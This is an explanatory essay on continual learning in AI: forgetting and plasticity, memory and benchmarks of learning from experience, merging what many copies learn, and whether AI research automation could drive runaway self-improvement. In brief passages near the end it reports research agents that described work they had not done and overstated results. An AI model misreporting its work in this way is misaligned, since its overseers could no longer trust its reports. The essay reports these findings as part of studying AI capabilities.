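At YouTube, the misleading reward was clicks. The 2016 paper *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, by Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, explains that ranking videos by how often people click on them tends to promote deceptive videos that viewers don't finish. YouTube therefore trained its ranking model to predict how long people would watch. Watch time is harder to fake than a click, but it doesn't measure whether viewers were glad they watched.

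These systems became very profitable, and to some extent they had a usage loop, because better recommendations keep people on a site and produce more data. But they did not improve at a runaway pace, which is some evidence that live learning at an enormous scale is not enough by itself. It is weak evidence about a general learner, because predicting clicks more accurately does not improve the method of learning, which means g in the growth equation was close to zero.

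Runaway improvement is a greater concern with coding agents, because a better one could help write the software that trains its successor. Cursor's published results don't show whether training on live use is also making Composer, its coding model, learn faster.

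## Keeping new knowledge and combining it across copies

Training a neural network on something new can damage abilities it already has, so Cursor tests every new version of Composer for such losses before releasing it. If a model keeps learning for years, its developer has to prevent this damage at every update. If thousands of copies learn at once, the developer also has to combine their lessons without one lesson damaging another.

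### Why new training damages old abilities

Suppose a tiny bookkeeping model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. It gives each invoice a score:

score = w₁ × (1 if the supplier is foreign, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 if the invoice is for freight, otherwise 0)

If the score is positive, the model adds the cost to stock. If it is negative, the model books an expense.

The developer first trains the model on foreign freight invoices, which should score +1. Both weights start at zero, and training raises them equally until each is 0.5. The developer then trains the model on foreign software subscriptions, which should score −1. Software invoices involve only w₁, so training lowers it to −1. The model now gets software right, but it has lost what it learned about freight, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Freight now scores −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the model books it as an expense again.

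The model could have learned both lessons, since w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2 make both scores correct. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of invoice would have found those values. Training on one kind after the other caused the damage. Large networks run the same risk because many of their weights are used for several skills.

Forgetting is often less complete than it looks. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen cites studies in which the damage was worst in a network's final layers, so that retraining those layers recovered much of the lost ability. Larger networks also forget less, partly because different tasks require changes that overlap less. Developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. But *CGL*, a paper on training agents to operate computer programs, reports that agents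 trained with existing methods still forget old tasks as the programs change.

### Protecting what the model knows

Here is how the main remedies would work on the two-weight model when it moves from freight to software.

| Method | Weights afterwards | Freight score (should be +1) | Software score (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −1 and 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Replay old freight invoices during training | −1 and 2 | +1 | −1 |
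| Freeze w₁ | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Allow only changes that leave the freight score alone | −1 and 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Add −1.5 to w₁ for software only | 0.5 and 0.5, plus the add-on | +1 | −1 |

Replay is the simplest method, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Transformer describes the extreme case, in which updating a model means retraining it on everything it already learned plus the new material. Cursor's five-hour updates show that developers don't always have to retrain on everything, at least for small changes to a model that does one kind of work.

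Freezing a weight fully protects what the model learned about freight but prevents it from learning software. Milder versions let important weights move but penalize large changes to them during training. The fourth method works here because lowering w₁ and raising w₂ by the same amount leaves the freight score unchanged. The model might be unable to learn a third kind of invoice without disturbing the first two lessons, which now fix both weights. A model with billions of weights has far more room to learn, though each protected lesson still uses some of it.

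Add-on weights, such as those trained with low-rank adaptation, avoid the damage, but the system must select the right add-on for each task. This is easy when each customer has its own add-on, but harder when an invoice doesn't fit any known category.

### When a network stops being able to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of image tasks in a row, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear model. Over time, many of the network's units stopped responding or became redundant, which left less of the network available to learn new tasks.

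Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step to ordinary training:

1. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the network's output.
2. Every so often, it picks one of the least useful units and gives it new random input weights.
3. It sets that unit's output weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while, so that the unit has time to become useful.

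This method kept the network able to learn throughout the image tasks. It does not by itself prevent forgetting, and later researchers found that it did poorly in a more demanding test based on the online game Agar.io. Lampinen points out that common techniques, such as keeping weights small, also preserve much of a network's plasticity. Some researchers think the abrupt switches between tasks in these experiments exaggerate the problem. A deployed model's work might change more gradually, though some changes, such as a tax reform, would still be sudden.

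### Whether notes can replace weight updates

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a model cannot avoid the trouble of changing its weights just by keeping good notes. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he distinguishes keeping track of information from acquiring new ways of thinking. He argues that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the intervening twenty years of learning.

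Byrnes imagines sealing a "country of geniuses" in a data centre for the equivalent of a century. If the geniuses were human, they would have produced new sciences and schools of philosophy by the time it was opened. To test whether language models with fixed weights could do the same, he imagines giving one a huge textbook on a science completely unlike anything in its training. He predicts that the model could not understand the field well enough to criticise or build on it.

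Byrnes imagines a developer who removes all linear algebra from a model's training data, then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices and how to multiply them. But it writes one token at a time, and for each token it processes the text through a fixed number of layers. Byrnes thinks that is too few steps to learn many unfamiliar concepts that build on one another. Writing notes would only give the model more text to understand with the same unchanged weights. A student's brain, however, changes over weeks of study, so the student can come to understand pages that made no sense at first.

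Readers objected that the model's own writing could supply the missing steps. It could work out one concept, explain it in terms it can process easily, and use that explanation to reach the next. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write such explanations well. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the disagreement about what a sufficiently good explanation could do is unresolved. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* proposes a smaller test of whether a system can combine new facts with old knowledge, revise outdated beliefs, and use a fact when a question refers to it only indirectly.

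*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that most practical work doesn't need new weights. After each task, the model would write short memories that stay in its context and longer documentation that it can look up. In the essay's example, a model has a million-token context and reserves half for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a better model that can compress the old memories and continue the work. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total, that half would last more than a year.

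Models could also learn to write better notes. The essay suggests scoring a model partly on how well fresh copies perform with its notes, on both similar and unrelated tasks, and penalizing longer notes. It only sketches this idea and reports no experiment. It also acknowledges that, with this approach, real gains in intelligence come only when the developer trains the next model.

This is probably enough for the furniture importer's books. The assistant already understands freight, stock and tax, and mostly needs to learn how one firm handles them. Byrnes's argument matters more for work that requires concepts nobody has taught the model, but it has limits even there. Lampinen notes that language models have produced new mathematical insights without learning continually, and Byrnes says his argument does not rule out superintelligence from language models. But if notes mainly store facts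 about customers, a runaway would still need another source of faster learning.

### Measuring whether experience helps

A strong model may score highly without having learned from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) separates initial ability from learning. It gave models sequences of related tasks in six areas, including software, sales forecasting, disease outbreaks and poker. Each sequence contains a pattern that a model can discover only by doing the tasks.

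In one sequence, the model answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher reward the fewer it uses. A model that works out what the names mean should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes data formats, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

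Each system does every task twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start. The benchmark then calculates

gain = (average reward with experience − average reward from a fresh start) ÷ (maximum reward − average reward from a fresh start)

If a model saves 40% of its queries from a fresh start and 55% with experience, its gain is 25%, because it improved by 15 of the 60 percentage points available. The best system in the test had a gain of about 25%.

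| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
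| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15 |

Keeping everything worked at least as well as the more elaborate memory systems. This may not hold over longer periods, because each sequence had only tens of tasks, and an assistant that kept a year's invoices would run out of room. The tests also included no system that updates its weights. Gains varied widely by subject. Models learned to forecast sales within a few attempts, but learned almost nothing from a series of medical studies full of misleading correlations.

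Models sometimes forgot what they had learned and sometimes disregarded it. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes a model that decided its sales forecast was too high, lowered it too far, and then went back to the original figure instead of trying something in between. Another model dismissed the right information in its notepad as belonging to a different study. Models also persisted in early mistakes after feedback had exposed them.

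Test results depend heavily on how the tasks relate to one another. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks designed so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later, and compared them with ordinary sequences that offered no such guarantee. Memory systems differed clearly on the designed sequences. On the ordinary ones, and on separate tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. Real jobs probably fall somewhere in between, with more repetition in bookkeeping, where the same suppliers appear every month, than in consulting, where the same problem may never recur.

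### Results from newer models

The models in those results are no longer the strongest, and Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still lead Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), released in October, tested newer models. It contains 120 professional jobs, each with five assignments that build on each other. An agent that fails an assignment can't attempt the rest of that job. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 33.2% of assignments.

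The best system's scores don't show whether it learned from experience. An agent that passed 75% of the assignments it reached, with no change from first to last, would complete about 46% of all assignments and 24% of jobs. The best system's results would therefore fit either an agent that was good at its work and learned nothing, or one that learned just enough to keep up with harder assignments. Allowing a second attempt after feedback raised the typical system's score by 5.3 percentage points, but part of that gain comes from having another try.

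A board game gives clearer evidence about recent progress. Epoch AI has models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure wilderness adventure with 21 objectives, and lets them take notes between games. Its July report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games. They kept choosing similar decks of cards and used them up too quickly.

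By October, that had changed. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting when it could play ten games instead of two. Other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI scored each run by the better of its last two games, so the longer run allowed eight games of practice. An outside audit had criticised the test for making learning harder than necessary, and Epoch AI accepts that a better setup might reveal larger gains.

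This is evidence that newer models can get more from the same experience with their weights fixed, which is what g measures in the growth equation. But developers trained those models in the usual way, so the game doesn't show that a model's own practice makes it better at learning the next game. Longer runs of 18 games also added so little that Epoch AI stopped paying for them, although many of the models it tried had barely learned from ten games.

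### Three ways to combine what copies learn

A copy that learns well and forgets nothing still improves only itself. Patel's argument depends on the developer merging what that copy has learned with what copies in other jobs have learned, which raises problems that a single learner doesn't have.

One method is to average the copies' weight updates. Suppose two copies of the tiny bookkeeping model start with both weights at zero. One masters freight and ends with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The other masters software and ends with −1 and 0. Averaging them gives −0.25 and 0.25. The merged model has only partly learned software, and its score for freight is zero, which favors neither answer.

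Repeating the averaging helps. If the developer sends the average back to both copies, lets each train fully on its own invoices and averages again, the weights move towards −1 and 2, which give correct answers on both tasks. Both scores come within 0.1 of their targets after 16 rounds. Copies that work apart for a year and merge only once would not get this gradual correction. They may also store similar skills in different weights, so averaging would damage both. *Agent-Dice* (2026) presents a method intended to separate the parts of updates that agree from those that conflict, and reports good results for agents that use computer interfaces and tools.

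Averaging can't resolve a real disagreement between firms. One firm may want small freight bills added to the cost of stock, while another treats them as expenses because the sums are trivial. If the invoices look identical, the merged score ends up near zero or follows whichever firm has more invoices.

The developer could instead collect every copy's records and train one model on them together. This avoids learning tasks one after another, and it lets the developer remove bad examples first. The two firms' rules still conflict unless the training data shows which firm each invoice came from. With that label, the model can learn both rules, but it may also memorise facts about particular customers. The model may also learn little or nothing from a rare example, such as an unusual billing error that one hospital discovers among a million routine invoices.

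Written lessons are the easiest to share, inspect and delete, but they pile up quickly. At the rate in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, 10,000 copies would write 100 million tokens of memories a day, 200 times the space set aside for a single model in the essay. So the copies would have to search a shared library for the few notes that apply.

A good lesson can do harm if agents retrieve it in the wrong situations. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gave agents 12 rounds of code repairs and varied only how widely they could retrieve each lesson. This determined whether a lesson that helped with one kind of repair raised or lowered overall performance. Mixing tasks can also lower performance. In *LifeMem* (2026), a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when similar tasks arrived together and 39.6 when they arrived in random order. Holding back new experiences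 until five of the same kind had accumulated raised the random-order score to 41.6. A library shared across a whole economy would receive experiences in an order closer to random.

The library also needs maintenance, which can damage it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports this problem, and *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) describes how revising a written skill to suit recent tasks can weaken an earlier ability. The agent in effect forgets, even though its weights haven't changed. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) found that successive improvements to an agent added up only when the process checked each change for harm to earlier results. A developer pooling lessons from thousands of firms would need such checks for every kind of work the model does, including work that few customers do.

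### Customers who keep their data to themselves

Many of the most useful lessons come from records that the developer may not be allowed to use. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms barred it from training models on customers' content, and OpenAI promised business customers that it would not train on theirs by default. A hospital or law firm may also have duties of confidentiality that it cannot waive in return for the discounts Patel expects developers to offer.

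If nine in ten firms refuse to share their experience, the pooled model receives a tenth of it. In the growth model, that would leave the pooled model with about 32% of the capability it would have had with all the experience if a = 0.5, or 79% if a = 0.1. The loss would be uneven. The model could become excellent at retail accounts but remain mediocre at hospital accounts, for example, because the firms with the most sensitive work are the most likely to refuse.

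Sharing only weight updates keeps the original records with the customer, but *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that someone who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct the images or text used to compute it. Removing names from written lessons helps, but a lesson such as "our largest supplier is about to go bankrupt" is sensitive even without names. If a customer later withdraws permission, the developer can delete a written lesson in seconds but may have to retrain a model to remove what it learned from that customer's data.

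Some companies are planning for a future in which what each copy learns isn't merged into one model. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram imagine everyone having their own model that is always training. A firm could then teach its model everything it knows without helping a competitor. But its model wouldn't learn from other firms' corrections either, so the garden centre would have to correct its own freight entries.

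### What developers have merged so far

Google has combined what about 1.5 million phones learned into one model, but the model was very small and every phone was learning the same task. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard et al., 2018) describes how the model, which had 1.4 million weights, was trained to predict the next word on phone keyboards. Training took 3,000 rounds of averaging over four to five days.

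Cursor's live training of Composer is closer to Patel's proposal and uses a much larger model. But Cursor's users are all writing software, so a lesson from one project has a good chance of helping with another.

Experiments with written lessons cover more kinds of work but are far smaller, usually involving one agent and a few dozen or a few hundred tasks. There appears to be no published test in which copies of a large model spend months in very different jobs, merge what they learned, and then do each job as well as the copies that stayed in it.

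## Self-improvement in the laboratory compared with learning in the world

Runaway improvement might not require learning from users. AI companies use AI in their own research, where they own the records and can check many results within hours. If AI kept improving its own design there, the vague feedback and private data that slow learning from users would matter much less, and so would a ban on learning after release. But an AI that improved this way might be good at little besides AI research.

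### Why Reed expects an isolated AI to stall

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. He starts from the claim that skill comes from practice. A language model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe, which Reed attributes to what developers have given models to practise. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, says an engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. If such training produced general ability, Reed would expect developers to have shown it by now.

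For most work, AI has little to practise on, and even a learner that needs a thousand times less data is no better off where there is none. Programming is an exception because the internet contains countless finished programs. For closing a funding round or running a company, it contains mostly advice and commentary. Reed compares learning from this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to make AI as good at coding as it is, and he thinks most other jobs are in that position now.

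Reed doesn't think simulation can replace experience in the world. A laboratory without access to the real task can't tell whether its simulation rewards the right thing. For example, on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real programs, the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up what customers will pay for a new product, because the customers haven't decided yet. Reed's own example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, but the plan is useless within about five minutes of starting to play.

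The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep raising its test scores without becoming much better at anything outside the laboratory.

The claim about practice fits current models well, but it may not hold for a better learner, since people often become useful within months in jobs they have never practised. Reed also overstates the shortage of data. The importer's invoices and the accountant's corrections already exist, but the AI company doesn't have them. Reed says companies could get such data by deploying models and persuading customers to share it, or by running businesses of their own, which would be slow and expensive.

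### Inventing the learner first

Forethought agrees that today's models transfer poorly from one job to another, but expects AI companies to solve the problem in a different order. AI would first match people at AI research. It would then improve itself rapidly inside a data centre and invent a much more efficient way of learning. It would learn the economy's other jobs only after that.

This plan depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can master either game. Engineers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use the same ability to learn string theory. The laboratory would therefore only have to produce an algorithm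 that could quickly learn bookkeeping, rather than a network already trained to do it.

Forethought suggests a way to find such a learner:

1. Develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics.
2. Test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government computer systems, along with a few real-world tasks.
3. Keep revising the method until it works well on tasks it wasn't developed for.

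The company would then gather data on ordinary jobs. For example, Forethought's scheme of recording 1,000 people in each job would yield about 300 years of experience per job in four months. Whether that is enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. The table assumes that the job takes a person three years to learn and that watching a recording teaches as much as doing the work.

| Data the AI needs, compared with a person | Experience needed | Time for 1,000 people to record it |
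|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 years | 1 day |
| 10 times as much | 30 years | 11 days |
| 100 times as much | 300 years | 4 months |
| 1,000 times as much | 3,000 years | 3 years |
| 1 million times as much | 3 million years | 3,000 years |

Forethought expects AI to match or exceed human efficiency by this stage, so its estimate leaves a large margin. But the assumption about recordings is generous, because a person who watches an accountant doesn't learn which of their own entries the accountant would have corrected. Recordings made from February to May would also miss the December year-end, however many people were recorded.

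Forethought concedes that several problems could slow the explosion. AI may match human researchers partly because it has read millions of pages about current techniques. No such pages will exist for the techniques it invents, so it may understand them less well. Developers have also improved training data by drawing on human experts, but an AI that surpasses those experts will have to produce better examples itself. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

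It also argues that they wouldn't stop the acceleration. If four successive steps would have taken 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, a 50% delay makes them 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. This holds if the percentage delay stays the same. To cancel the acceleration in this example, the factor by which the steps are lengthened would have to double each time, from 1.5 to 3, 6 and 12. Forethought gives reasons to think the percentage delay won't grow, but no measurements.

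The longest delays may come before and after the intelligence explosion. Forethought accepts that a shortage of good examples might significantly delay the automation of AI research itself. Afterwards, companies may refuse to share their data, and some jobs are so specific that the AI would have to shadow the only person who does them. Forethought guesses that AI would still learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

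### The gap between people and models

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) calculates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 50,000 to a million times as many, depending on the model.

This comparison leaves out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including it would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, and 100 trillion is only a thousand times 100 billion. But he argues that people who are born blind or deaf miss much of this input without being less intelligent. He also rejects the idea that evolution did most of the training in advance, because the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, whereas a leading model's weights take up terabytes.

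Larger models learn more from the same text, but Patel argues that size alone can't close the gap. He uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 research on Chinchilla, a language model:

prediction error = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. A larger model reduces only the middle term. When a developer makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power, that term is about 82% as large as the last one. With infinitely many weights, the middle term would disappear, and the last term could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the error above its old level. The model would then need about 8.5 times less text to reach the same error, a factor Patel gives as roughly ten.

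The formula is about predicting text, which people do worse than models, so it doesn't strictly limit how fast a model could learn a job. Forethought's plan depends on how much new data an already trained model needs to learn one more job, rather than on a lifetime total. Patel argues that this amount is large too, because developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, and a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times during training.

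Patel doesn't think inefficient learning prevents AI from being useful. A developer can spread the cost of training a model on a common task over billions of sessions. Unusual problems are harder to train for in advance, and Patel says the laboratories plan to automate AI research and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether the automated researchers can do this.

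Patel, Reed and Forethought all doubt that training has clearly become much more sample-efficient, and they suspect that better data explains much of the progress. If so, the estimates of r, the returns to research effort, may partly measure how quickly developers have collected good examples, which would make them weaker evidence of how quickly AI could invent a better learner.

### Judging a learner without the work it is for

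Reed asks how automated researchers could tell which of two new learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Forethought replies that digital tasks already vary enormously and that AI can create many more. On this view, a method that transfers from programming to unfamiliar government software has already handled a very different kind of task, so it will probably work in a hospital as well.

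Forethought's examples show that a method can transfer, but the conditions were favourable. AlphaZero had exact rules and unlimited practice games in both chess and Go, and the Transformer had large collections of images or recordings. These successes don't show that a learner developed with quick, accurate feedback would still work well when its feedback is an auditor's verdict that arrives nine months late.

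Tests of existing methods give Reed some support. The memory systems that Shu and colleagues compared, and the self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, performed very differently on different sets of tests, so a laboratory that relied on one kind of test could have badly misjudged either. On the other hand, newer models learned more than older ones from repeatedly playing Earthborne Rangers, a game with little obvious connection to AI research.

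Researchers might need only a limited number of real tasks to compare learners, since a few hundred results from each are usually enough to reveal a difference of ten percentage points in success rates. But they also have to give each learner time to learn. Testing how well a learner improves from one year's accounts to the next takes more than a year, even with a thousand firms. A laboratory could therefore recognise a major advance with limited access to the world, but it would take a long time to refine a learner for work whose results arrive slowly.

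Both sides think AI needs real-world experience to become good at ordinary jobs. Reed expects that experience to determine the pace of improvement throughout. In Forethought's account, runaway improvement happens first, in a data centre, and learning from the economy then produces a large jump.

### Mathematics, where a machine can check the answer

AI's results in mathematics show how much it can achieve without feedback from users. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That version was ready a day after the original proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed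 open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results. That is more than it counted for the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

This supports Forethought's claim that an AI doesn't always need better human examples to surpass human experts, at least when checking an answer is easier than finding it.

But AI can fail at most problems and still make great progress if something reliably identifies the successes. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model's 722 manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems, about 9%. According to the Xena Project, a group that works on computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for checking the proof. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI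 withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

In mathematics, a 9% success rate can produce hundreds of results. But if an AI wrote 100 business plans and nine were good, a company might have to try many of them to find out which, and the bad ones would cost money. Mathematicians had also stated the problems precisely beforehand, and a proof needs no facts beyond its premises. But an AI can't deduce how a particular importer treats small freight bills, so someone has to tell it or let it find out.

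### How well AI does AI research

Some AI research resembles mathematics because the researcher can measure success quickly. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run faster without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend on how slow the original program was, so they don't mean that Claude could speed up a real training run 52-fold.

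Claude has also done well when it had to choose the experiments. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0% (the weak supervisor's own performance) to 100% (the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers). Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, and the agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In a later Anthropic study, agents looked for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and flattery. Their best method beat experienced researchers' ideas and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

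Inventing a good training method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent one as good as a recent human method they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The test covers only one discovery, and the human method may have been unusually good.

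Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results as if for a leading conference, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

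The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas closely resembled the researchers' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and treated weak negative results as findings. In dozens of rounds of review, their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half of the money unspent.

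The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failures.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine leading AI agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, in fields from quantum computing to plasma physics. Scientists at US national laboratories had set conditions for each follow-up, and none of the 135 met them all. The agents' papers failed an integrity check in 114 cases, most often because the agent described work it hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results. If such agents chose the next generation's training methods from one another's reports, they could waste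 a lot of computing power on methods that don't work.

### How much AI speeds up a laboratory

AI can speed up research without being able to do a whole project. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

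The 26% figure is also a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74% as long and so be about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would be ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude takes time too and someone has to review what it does.

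Anthropic's other figures are also hard to convert into a speed. By the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, prompted a discussion of this figure. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still required the same amount of that work, then even writing code instantly could at most double their output. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that they are using code differently, perhaps by trying many more product ideas and finding good ones at the same rate as before.

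In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thought was somewhat too high. METR (2026) had criticised a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also said that staff would need roughly ten times the observed gain for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making research labour about five times as fast would be enough.

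The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Using an index that combines many tests, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

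Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Reed would expect an isolated laboratory to improve fastest on these tasks, so the result doesn't show that he is wrong about other kinds of work.

It is, however, direct evidence of faster progress without any breakthrough in learning from users. Cotra says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But as with retraining on user data, a single change of pace isn't enough to show that the gains are compounding.

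### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 before METR's assessment, describes three ways AI development might go. In one, progress stalls, perhaps because good research judgment doesn't come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off. But many of those measurements use tasks with clear goals, so they may not detect a lack of judgment that could cause a stall.

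Anthropic thinks the evidence points to a future in which AI does most of the development work while people choose the goals and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. Human effort would still limit the pace, as it already does at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than staff can review it.

In the remaining future, AI designs and builds its own successors, and computing power largely sets the pace. This requires AI to develop the judgment that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked. As evidence that Claude's judgment is improving, Anthropic cites a test based on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude was shown the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the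 suggestion from the best Claude model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview in 64%.

Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. In 127 other cases, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred Claude's only about 20% of the time. The results show improvement between models, but a researcher also has to make good decisions when nobody has picked out the moment that matters. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that current evidence may not be enough to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

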